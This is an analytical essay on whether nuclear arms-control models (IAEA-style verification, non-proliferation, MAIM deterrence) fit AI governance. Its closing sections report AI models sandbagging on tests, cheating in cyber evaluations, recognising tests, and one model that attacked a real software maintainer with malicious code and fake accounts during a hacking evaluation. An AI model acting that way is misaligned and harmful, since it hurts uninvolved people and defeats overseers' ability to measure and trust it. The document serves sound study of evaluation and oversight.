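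where the halving time is how long algorithms take to cut the required computation in half. Take a model that needs 10²⁶ operations and the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty. The ratio is 100, which is about 6.6 halvings. The table applies three illustrative rates to the earlier example, in which 32,500 H100 chips completed the larger run in 90 days.

| Halving time | Years until the model fits within the limit | H100s needed for a 90-day run after five years |
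|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 | 32 |
| 1 year | 6.6 | 1,000 |
| 2 years | 13.3 | 5,700 |

At the fastest rate, inspectors who started out looking for a site the size of a large factory would be looking for a few racks of computers five years later.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call non-proliferation "brittle" because a policy that relies on one chokepoint can fail all at once if someone finds a much cheaper way to train models. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. If non-proliferation gains only those months, they would put the effort into helping society withstand misuse instead.

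Governments could try to prevent proliferation for longer, but Kapoor and Narayanan think that would require ever greater powers. Officials would have to restrict open models, license new ones, and perhaps control what researchers publish. Each new digital technology could bring another demand for such powers, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of non-proliferation to say in advance at what point they would stop expanding these powers.

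The research restrictions and adjustable limits in MIRI's draft treaty would slow the erosion shown in the table. But the research restrictions also bear out Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that controls on hardware lead to controls on research.

However, the estimate of a few months applies to a world in which companies publish the weights of capable models and sell access to better ones. An agreement that stopped frontier training everywhere would leave other developers without new frontier models to copy, so the current gap does not show how long such an agreement would last. Whether the extra time justified the intrusion would depend mainly on how dangerous the forbidden models were.

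### Release to the public

Non-proliferation is meant to prevent theft, sale and secret assistance. It has never involved an owner who wants as many people as possible to have the technology. Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT gained a million users in days and 100 million in months.

Panda and the political scientist Christopher David LaRoche argue in a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay that nuclear weapons offer no parallel to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability" (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

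A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the weights and can cut off a customer, but a company that publishes the weights cannot take them back, and anyone who downloads them can remove many of the safeguards with a little more training. The objection is therefore strongest for open models. An international agency's finding that no country was secretly training a dangerous model would be of little use if anyone could download an equally capable one.

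This shows only that limits have to apply before a model is released, not that they are pointless. Klyman and Piliero think governments can control who builds cutting-edge models, because few countries can make the chips, but that preventing misuse or spread afterwards is close to impossible. They prefer agreements on how states behave, but the same reasoning would support a limit on training.

### Agreement on the danger

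Other critics accept that limits might be desirable but doubt that states would create an agency to enforce them. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. By contrast, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, and fear of nuclear war helped create the IAEA and the 1968 treaty. Afina and Lewis also worried that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from existing harms, especially to minorities and people in developing countries.

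That month, Stewart (2023) drew a more general lesson in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, which was that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of. Stewart wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, but that work to identify such paths was under way and had to continue.

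The nuclear record only partly supports this. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations. The plan failed even though every government understood what the bomb could do. The IAEA followed in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop proliferation. Several people involved in the early years thought they could not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA was also a bid for American leadership and a way to make nuclear technology respectable.

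Agreement on the danger may be necessary, but it was not enough. Hatz reports that, according to Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it expected the plan to preserve American dominance. In their account, the 1968 treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

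AI may lack this shared interest even if governments come to agree about the risk. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare their large training runs to each other. Such a deal makes sense if neither country expects a small lead to last. If the leader expects its lead to become a permanent monopoly, it has little reason to take part, because declaring its runs would warn its rival and reduce the value of winning. Daley therefore borrows the methods of arms control for AI but does not assume that the strategic conditions behind them will exist.

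### Companies, governments and the agency's record

Companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises Stewart's argument, which includes the objection that private enterprise dominates AI. The concern is that an agency made up of governments would deal with technology that governments do not own and may not understand.

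The contrast between state-controlled nuclear technology and privately developed AI holds for weapons, which states have always monopolised, but is weaker for the civilian industry that the IAEA inspects. RSIS (2023), a Singapore research school, notes that the United States kept nuclear technology under tight government control in the 1940s and opened it to commercial use in the 1950s for fear of falling behind. Safeguards apply to private nuclear operators through their governments, which could bind AI companies in the same way if they had the necessary laws.

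Most governments would need to pass those laws first. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. This is an objection to starting with an agency, and it would weaken as national regulation improved.

Critics also disagree about how well the IAEA has worked. Watson, in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, says that if the warnings about AI are right and the world answers with an IAEA-style solution, "we're already doomed". Afina and Lewis, who oppose the model for other reasons, call the agency's safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. Both judgments go too far. Inspectors also missed secret facilities in Libya, Syria and Iran, but no state has built a bomb while still a member of the 1968 treaty. A similar record would be reassuring for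 a technology that takes many years to develop in secret, but much less so for one where a single undetected violation could do irreversible harm within months.

The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from the AI, nuclear and national security fields in February 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants doubted anyone could create a complete AI equivalent of the non-proliferation system in one step. They had doubts about both the goal and the way to reach it, and preferred to begin with narrower measures, such as voluntary commitments and regular talks between experts.

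### What there is to inspect

Afina and Lewis add a technical objection. Nuclear weapons need special materials, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them. AI is "essentially software-based", so they conclude that methods like the IAEA's would not work for AI.

Afina and Lewis are right that a finished model leaves no traces to detect, but this isn't true of the chips that train it. They mention the heavy investment and supercomputers but not the possibility of inspecting those computers, so their conclusion is too broad.

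Panda, who wrote a background paper for the February meeting, thinks compute is a poor stand-in for fissile material. The IAEA can use physics to estimate roughly how much plutonium or uranium is enough for a bomb, but no similar calculation shows how much compute is dangerous.

Arms control has used arbitrary limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, although a 151-kiloton test is not much worse than a 149-kiloton one. The limit only had to be one that both sides accepted and could measure. But a limit that is easy to verify may still fail to prevent the harm, as Baker and colleagues concede. Panda's objection therefore casts doubt on what a successful inspection would prove, not on the inspection methods themselves.

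Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, think the difficulty lies in telling civilian from military uses. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Arms control is easier when a weapon is distinct from civilian technology, or when the technology has few other uses. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure, whereas AI is used throughout the economy and its military and civilian versions often work identically. Inspectors would therefore have to examine many military and economic secrets to find a violation. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

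One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and profitable markets.

The dead zone is a serious problem for a treaty that forbids military AI and permits the rest. A limit on the total computation in any training run avoids part of this problem, because inspectors would only have to establish how large the run was, not what the model was for. But the limit would also stop useful civilian models, so Horowitz and Kahn's complaint about restricting a technology with so many uses applies here too. Inspectors would also still have to enter sites that hold valuable secrets.

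Panda also suggests that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, may never have a "Hiroshima moment". Models may improve step by step while companies and armies gradually adopt them, and outsiders may not learn at once of a breakthrough in another country. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (2025) makes the same point about superintelligence, for which nobody is likely to have an equivalent of the paper filters that caught debris from the Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Some senior American officials refused to believe even that evidence until they saw other intelligence, and Truman seems to have doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

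If this is right, inspectors who mistakenly find that nobody has crossed the limit could also go uncorrected for longer with AI than with nuclear weapons, where a test would expose the mistake.

### Command, safety and the Manhattan Project

Gibbons thinks writers have paid too little attention to three other parts of the comparison: who makes the decisions, how safety works, and the habit of calling AI a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb.

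In the United States, the president can order a nuclear launch alone. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to strike first, polls show most Americans are uncomfortable with this arrangement, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Gibbons compares the president to the heads of AI companies, who can decide almost alone to release a model that might harm millions of people. But a missile kills within half an hour of the order, while a released model does harm later, through the choices of the people who use it. The comparison is therefore useful as a warning about concentrated power but offers little guidance on controlling a model's users.

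Nuclear and AI safety also differ. Nuclear security is essentially a matter of controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, according to the Modern War Institute article. AI developers must also control a system that might outwit them. Rules from nuclear power can still help with the human side. Hatz found the research on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic, and one proposal in that research would require AI operators to show in advance that risks stay below a set level, as nuclear operators must. However, AI developers do not yet have reliable ways to show this.

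The Manhattan Project has inspired a policy that conflicts with non-proliferation. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and the following February the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers, and a race would take that time away. Participants at the February 2026 meeting added that the Manhattan Project label obscures who is building AI. The American government is not the main developer and cannot rely on central control and secrecy.

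Soviet spies obtained key information even from the Manhattan Project. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, infers that rivals would stay close behind any secret AI project, leaving it little time for safety research. This is a good argument against a crash programme, but not against an inspection agreement, which some of its supporters want in order to avoid a race.

### What Hatz's review defends

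Critics usually argue that AI and nuclear weapons are too different for one to guide policy on the other. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works, responds that many uses of the comparison do not require close similarity.

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works in English, then checked their reference lists for more. Hatz included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on nuclear technology, history or strategy, but excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. The remaining works covered the early years of a transformative technology, security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

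Hatz found that researchers often draw on nuclear history without treating it as a template. Some take concepts from it. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the logic of arms races and patent races, and concluded that investing in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Others look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. Still others use the plans of the 1940s to show that governments once seriously discussed giving an international body control of a dangerous technology, which makes equally bold ideas for AI easier to raise.

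Hatz's reply is a good answer to anyone who wants researchers to ignore nuclear history, but it gives much less support to an "IAEA for AI". Hatz accepts that transferring a policy directly would require the two technologies to be closely similar, and Horowitz and Kahn are criticising that kind of transfer. One of the lessons Hatz values is that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ, which the critics also conclude.

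The sample also favours the comparison, because Hatz looked for works that draw lessons from nuclear history and was unlikely to include any that dismissed it as irrelevant. The review shows how researchers use the comparison, but it does not measure whether their recommendations were sound. There is only one nuclear history to learn from, and researchers cannot observe how it would have gone under a different treaty.

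Using nuclear history as a warning also requires some similarity between the two cases. The failure of the Baruch Plan is informative about AI only if rivals would again see an offer of international control as an attempt to lock in a lead. That seems plausible, but it needs evidence from AI politics. The bolder plans carry a different risk, because a reader who remembers that statesmen discussed them, but not that they failed, will come away with the inflated hopes that Horowitz and Kahn describe.

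Klyman and Piliero mention a list of 55 analogies for AI and suggest learning from aviation, finance, biosecurity and other fields. For most questions about safety standards, those fields are probably at least as useful. Nuclear history is more useful for judging whether rival governments will admit inspectors and how they will respond to uncertain findings, because those questions depend less on whether the inspectors are counting plutonium or chips. Panda calls the analogy troubled overall but makes an exception for verification. Panda and McKeon advise AI researchers to settle definitions and prepare the technical work now, even though an agreement seems politically unlikely.

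## The case for restricting use or deterring rivals instead

Panda and McKeon want researchers to prepare technical work that would let governments check what rivals are developing. Governments could instead leave most development alone and agree to ban certain uses of AI, or threaten to stop any rival that gets too far ahead. Neither approach requires inspectors inside the leading countries' data centres, at least at first, and supporters of both cite nuclear precedents.

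### The norm against using nuclear weapons

No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This restraint is mostly a norm, a shared expectation about how states behave. The 1968 treaty restricts who may have nuclear weapons but not what the five nuclear-weapon states may do with them, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans their use. The norm took time to develop. In 1953 American policy was that nuclear weapons were as available for use as other munitions. By 1964 President Johnson was calling their use "a political decision of the highest order".

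Fear of retaliation explains some of this restraint but probably not all of it. The United States fought North Korea and North Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, even though neither country had any. But American leaders worried about how the Soviet Union and China would react, so these wars do not show how much the norm alone contributed.

Nobody has to search for violations of this norm, and in most cases the attacker would be obvious too. States have often agreed to restrict the use of weapons without inspection. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) lists nine arms agreements from 1868 to 1925, none of which provided for verification. All except the Washington Naval Treaty restricted how states could use weapons.

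The last of the nine, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Iraq had joined it but still used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. UN investigators confirmed the attacks, but other governments did little about them. A rule on use therefore also needs governments willing to respond to violations.

### A club with rules

Emery‑Xu and colleagues call their proposal for AI "NPT+", after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few countries would have the most powerful AI and stop others from acquiring it, mainly through export controls. These countries would also agree on norms for using it. Everyone else would get some of the benefits, for example by using models over the internet without receiving the weights.

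Officials would mostly track goods crossing borders, which is less intrusive than monitoring activity inside a country, and the United States and China would not have to open their data centres to each other. If the club had few members, there would also be few suspects when someone broke a norm. Members might have to disclose only their military doctrines, meaning how they plan to use AI, and could keep the systems themselves secret.

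The historical record also supports restricting use rather than development, according to Emery‑Xu and colleagues. They found no clear case in which major powers accepted limits on developing a powerful military technology that they could not replace with another. The major powers gave up biological weapons in 1972, when they already had nuclear ones, and the Soviet Union cheated anyway. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in space but not developing them. Deployment is easier to monitor than development, and easier to reverse if someone cheats.

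Emery‑Xu and colleagues consider NPT+ the most feasible international option but are much less sure that it would be enough. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, extra warheads were of little use, so the superpowers could agree to stop adding them. AI may never reach a point where further improvements matter so little. If every improvement gives its owner a further advantage, the club's members will keep cutting corners on safety to stay ahead, despite a norm about use.

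The club might also struggle to keep others out, because excluded countries would want the technology and companies inside the club would want to sell it. After the Cold War, the strict Western system of export controls gave way to a weaker one, the Wassenaar Arrangement. If ordinary businesses come to depend on the same chips as advanced AI, few countries will accept being denied those chips.

### Rules for each application

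Governments can also regulate particular applications of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, rather than the underlying models. Regulators then don't have to classify the models as peaceful or dangerous, and a medical regulator already knows what a dangerous error in a hospital looks like. Countries can also act separately. Emery‑Xu and colleagues observe that if France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, the harm falls on Americans.

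The European Union's AI Act mainly regulates how AI is used. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes duties on high-risk uses, but it exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. The Act also regulates general-purpose models themselves, and its strictest rules for them normally apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

National rules work less well when countries are racing to develop AI. A government may weaken its own rules if it expects to gain from taking fewer precautions, and regulators have little power over secretive defence establishments.

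### Noticing a forbidden use and tracing it

Rules on use depend on somebody noticing a violation and identifying who was responsible. That is a safe assumption for a nuclear attack, but it may not be for AI, especially when a developer deploys it internally.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents and many molecules predicted to be far more toxic. A ban on designing poisons with AI would have covered this search, but outsiders would probably never have known about it if the researchers hadn't published it.

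The victim of a cyberattack often notices it eventually, but may not be able to prove who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications. Suppose victims notice half of all forbidden cyberattacks and trace 40 per cent of those to the right state. The attacker is then caught one time in five, so a penalty deters only if it costs more than five times what the attack gains. In general,

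penalty needed > gain ÷ (chance of being noticed × chance of being traced)

For a nuclear attack both chances are close to one, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain should be enough.

Penalties also work only if the victim can still impose them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that a single violation involving advanced AI might make the violator too powerful to punish. A state that believes this will want to act before the forbidden use takes place.

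### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for acting earlier comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Their reasoning runs as follows:

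1. A state gets close to building AI that would make it permanently superior to its rivals. The most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. The example in the paper is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human.
2. Its rivals expect to be in danger whatever happens. If the state controls the AI, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone.
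3. The rivals spy on the project and threaten to sabotage it if it gets too far.
4. The state knows that its data centres are large and hard to defend, so it expects the sabotage to work.
5. It therefore holds back. Its rivals face the same threat and hold back too.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position without a treaty, but they recommend several measures to stop the stalemate from turning into a war. States should tell each other in advance how they would respond, from spying to open hostilities. States should also build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only serves consumers. Finally, they should agree not to fortify their data centres. The precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable.

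The plan is meant to work alongside non-proliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to track AI chips so that terrorists and small hostile states cannot get them. They expect the stalemate to last only until states have better ways to check on each other.

### A threat that answers development

Nuclear deterrence and MAIM both rely on threats, but the threats respond to different things.

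| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | Progress towards decisive AI superiority |
| Purpose of the response | To punish the attacker | To stop the project |
| What the threatening state must know | That an attack has happened or is under way | How far the rival has got |

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to their critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept the difference. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which also aimed to stop a capability before it existed. They add that the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if it could not identify the saboteur.

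Attacking a nuclear program can make it harder to monitor. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the attacks of June 2025. Sabotaging an AI project might likewise end any inspections in place and encourage the developer to hide its next attempt.

States have also let a rival build the bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. This is only weak evidence against their prediction that states "will not sit by quietly", because a Chinese bomb threatened the United States much less than a rival's superintelligence might.

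### An unclear trigger

AI improves gradually, so no single event corresponds to a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China should act if the United States moves towards superintelligence in this way.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares the plan with seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that its main problem is the lack of a clear trigger. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model after training it, so foreign spies would know even less. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the trigger, but MIRI thinks waiting until then would leave very little time to respond.

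Inspections would make the trigger for sabotage easier to monitor, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent threat can be vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. States could begin by relying on espionage and add inspections later. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that, in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

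The example works because everyone would notice a cyberattack that blacked out a country. But two governments could honestly disagree about whether a company had fully automated its research. Relying on spies at first partly answers the charge of circularity, but the first threats would then be based on the weakest evidence.

MIRI would move the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, but the threat would then have to prevent advanced AI development altogether, not just its last and most dangerous step.

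### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of a false alarm. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and respond with sabotage. Spies who mainly count chips could also miss advances like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials because its developers had done more with less hardware.

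False alarms are a serious problem when real bids for superiority are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of large AI projects are real bids, and intelligence services raise the alarm over 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the other projects. Among 1,000 projects there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be wrong. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the services could mistake only about one in 190 of the other projects for a real bid.

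Nuclear forces have had false alarms too. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a malfunction, and he was confirmed right when no missiles arrived. A government that suspects a rival of nearing superintelligence may get no such confirmation however long it waits. Arnold adds that each side might attack early because it expected the other to.

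Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but argue that the race to superintelligence would create them with or without MAIM. They also argue that inspections and agreed responses would make mistakes less likely. This is a fair defence of the inspections but a less convincing one of the threats, because a government that has publicly promised to act may find it harder to ignore a doubtful alarm.

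### Whether sabotage would work, and what might follow

A state that gives up its project loses it, and so does a state that carries on and is sabotaged. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, therefore doubt that even a credible threat would make a state stop. Carrying on is a good bet, on average, as long as

chance that sabotage succeeds < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

where *G* is what the state gains if the project succeeds and *L* is what it loses if the sabotage does. If superintelligence is worth 20 times the cost of the project, sabotage would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter. MIRI doubts that it would. A developer can often restart its work, and in the war games that the essay describes, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either.

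A rival could also threaten wider damage. If that raised the loss to 20 times the project's cost, a 50 per cent chance of success would be enough to deter. But carrying out such a threat would come much closer to starting a war. A cautious government might also give up at lower odds than these.

Even limited sabotage could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that, under its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American superiority to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States could then ignore China's threats. Private ownership adds to the uncertainty. According to Modern War Institute, American AI companies are not military sites, and the United States has not declared which of them it would defend as if they were.

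Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states will come to see a bid for superintelligence as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because a state under threat would have to spend money on protection and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking its rivals. These benefits are more modest than the stable stalemate of the original plan.

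### Hidden and dispersed projects

To sabotage a rival's AI project, a state must first locate it. Wildeford and Delaney think the rival might conceal its data centres or spread the work over many sites, and Arnold notes that at least a dozen American laboratories already work on frontier models. Spying on all of them would be hard, and those being spied on might assume that the spies had come to steal the technology.

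Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily. They estimate that building one underground takes three to five times as long as building a normal one. This is a good argument as long as frontier training needs enormous sites, but it is much less certain that anyone could find a smaller hidden project in time. If no one could, MAIM would restrain only the states that build in the open.

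### Resilience instead of threats

Two of Iskander Rehman's co-authors at RAND have proposed alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict over AI by making the American AI industry more resilient. The name probably alludes to "riding out" a nuclear attack, or surviving it with enough weapons left to respond. During the Cold War, submarines and protected missile silos gave both superpowers this ability, so neither had to fire first for fear of losing its arsenal.

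This advice is nearly the opposite of MAIM's, although both draw on nuclear history. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that nobody dares to race, while Frelinger and Mueller want the industry to be hard to disrupt. The nuclear superpowers did both, leaving their cities exposed and keeping their weapons protected. An AI data centre may be more like a weapon or more like a city depending on its owner's plans, which a rival may not know.

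In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, the other co-author, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances instead of threatening preventive war. A state may find it hard to believe a promise of restraint from a rival that is about to gain overwhelming power. But accepting a false promise and attacking a harmless project are both serious mistakes, and a government cannot avoid either without some evidence of what its rival is doing.

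Rules on use depend on detecting use, which is easier than confirming development, because they assume that a violation will be as obvious as a nuclear explosion. MAIM depends on the harder task, because a state must infer how far a rival's project has progressed before anyone has used the result. NPT+ requires both, since its norms depend on detecting forbidden uses and its club depends on knowing who has the technology.

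## Can outsiders tell what an AI developer has built or used?

A nuclear test shows that a state can build a working bomb, and an explosion over a city shows that it has used one. Rules on AI would be far easier to enforce if models produced similar signals, but no outside instrument can detect when a company's model becomes able to break into a bank's computers. Outsiders depend on the tests a developer lets them run, what it publishes, and harm that victims notice.

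### No agreed point of success

A nuclear bomb has plainly worked if it explodes with the force of several thousand tons of TNT, but AI capability grows by degrees. Before governments could tell whether a rival had a dangerous model, they would have to specify how hard a task the model must complete, how often, with what tools and at what cost.

These choices change the answer a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability by a "time horizon". An 80 per cent time horizon of two hours means that a model succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The testers also cap the number of tokens, the fragments of words a language model reads and writes, that a model may use on each task. A higher cap gives the model more room to plan, try things and correct mistakes. According to UK AISI's *More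 compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the estimated horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. If a treaty banned models with a horizon above 8 hours, whether the same model was legal would depend on which cap the testers used.

Developers may not know what they have built either. The American company Anthropic did not train its Claude Mythos Preview model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The model's hacking skills came from its training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Unlike a state building a nuclear weapon, an AI company can acquire a restricted capability by accident, and may find out only if it runs the right test.

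### What a test can establish

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks with answers they can check. A common hacking test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Testers run each task several times and count the successes.

Retrieving the flag is strong evidence of a model's capability, but testers need to read the records to see how the model did it, because UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that models cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

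A failed test is much weaker evidence of what a model can do than a passed one, because the model might have succeeded with a larger token budget. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8 per cent of the tasks in the institute's hacking suite. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with budgets at least ten times the usual size for most sets. Newer models generally gained more from the extra tokens, so a test with a small fixed budget most understates the abilities of the newest models, which an agreement would be meant to limit.

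Testing a model only a few times can also miss a capability. If a model succeeds at a task once in 20 tries on average, all five of the runs that McFadyen and colleagues gave each model per task would fail 77 per cent of the time. An attacker who made 100 tries would have a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A low score can still be informative if it stops rising well before the budget runs out, because a larger budget would probably not change it much. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI ability, suggests that a single raw score is good enough in such cases. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that a score may also level off because testers limited the time or the number of steps. An inspector would have to show that the score levelled off because the model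 had reached its limit, not because of these restrictions.

### Models trained to hide what they can do

A developer that wanted to pass an inspection could train its model to do badly on purpose during it, which researchers call sandbagging. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem with their samples, because plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether investigators could catch models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make honest ones look suspicious. A second team had 160 working hours to find the sandbagging models. It classified only one of the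 five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the one it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

After the investigators trained the sandbagging models on a single correct answer from the test, both performed at full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. The method might still be useful to inspectors enforcing a capability limit, because they would learn what the model can do even if they could not prove bad faith. But they would need permission to train the developer's model, which is far more access than they would need to ask it questions.

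The contest was small, with one team of investigators and two sandbagging models made from the same original. A password-locked model may also be easier to unlock than one that hides its ability another way.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, even if its developer did not instruct it to. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning sometimes includes a statement that the situation is a test.

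An accident at UK AISI provides evidence on this question. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a hacking evaluation, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The models being tested had internet access, and some had acted against real people. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of that model's 43 runs.

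The institute published its investigation in October. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model had a permitted target but could also attack an outsider. They recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and how often its written reasoning described the results of its own actions as fabricated.

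| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Described results as fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The numbers are hard to interpret because recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. A model that treats its targets as simulated may attack more freely than it would in the real world, which overstates the danger, while one that thinks its conduct is being tested may hold back, which understates it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was such an extreme case that the investigators left it out of their replays of the July incident. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but their reasoning also raised the possibility of a conduct test much more often than Mythos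 5's, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were safer or just better at spotting the test.

Asking the model does not help much. In the replays, the investigators added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked every time the investigators let it continue the task.

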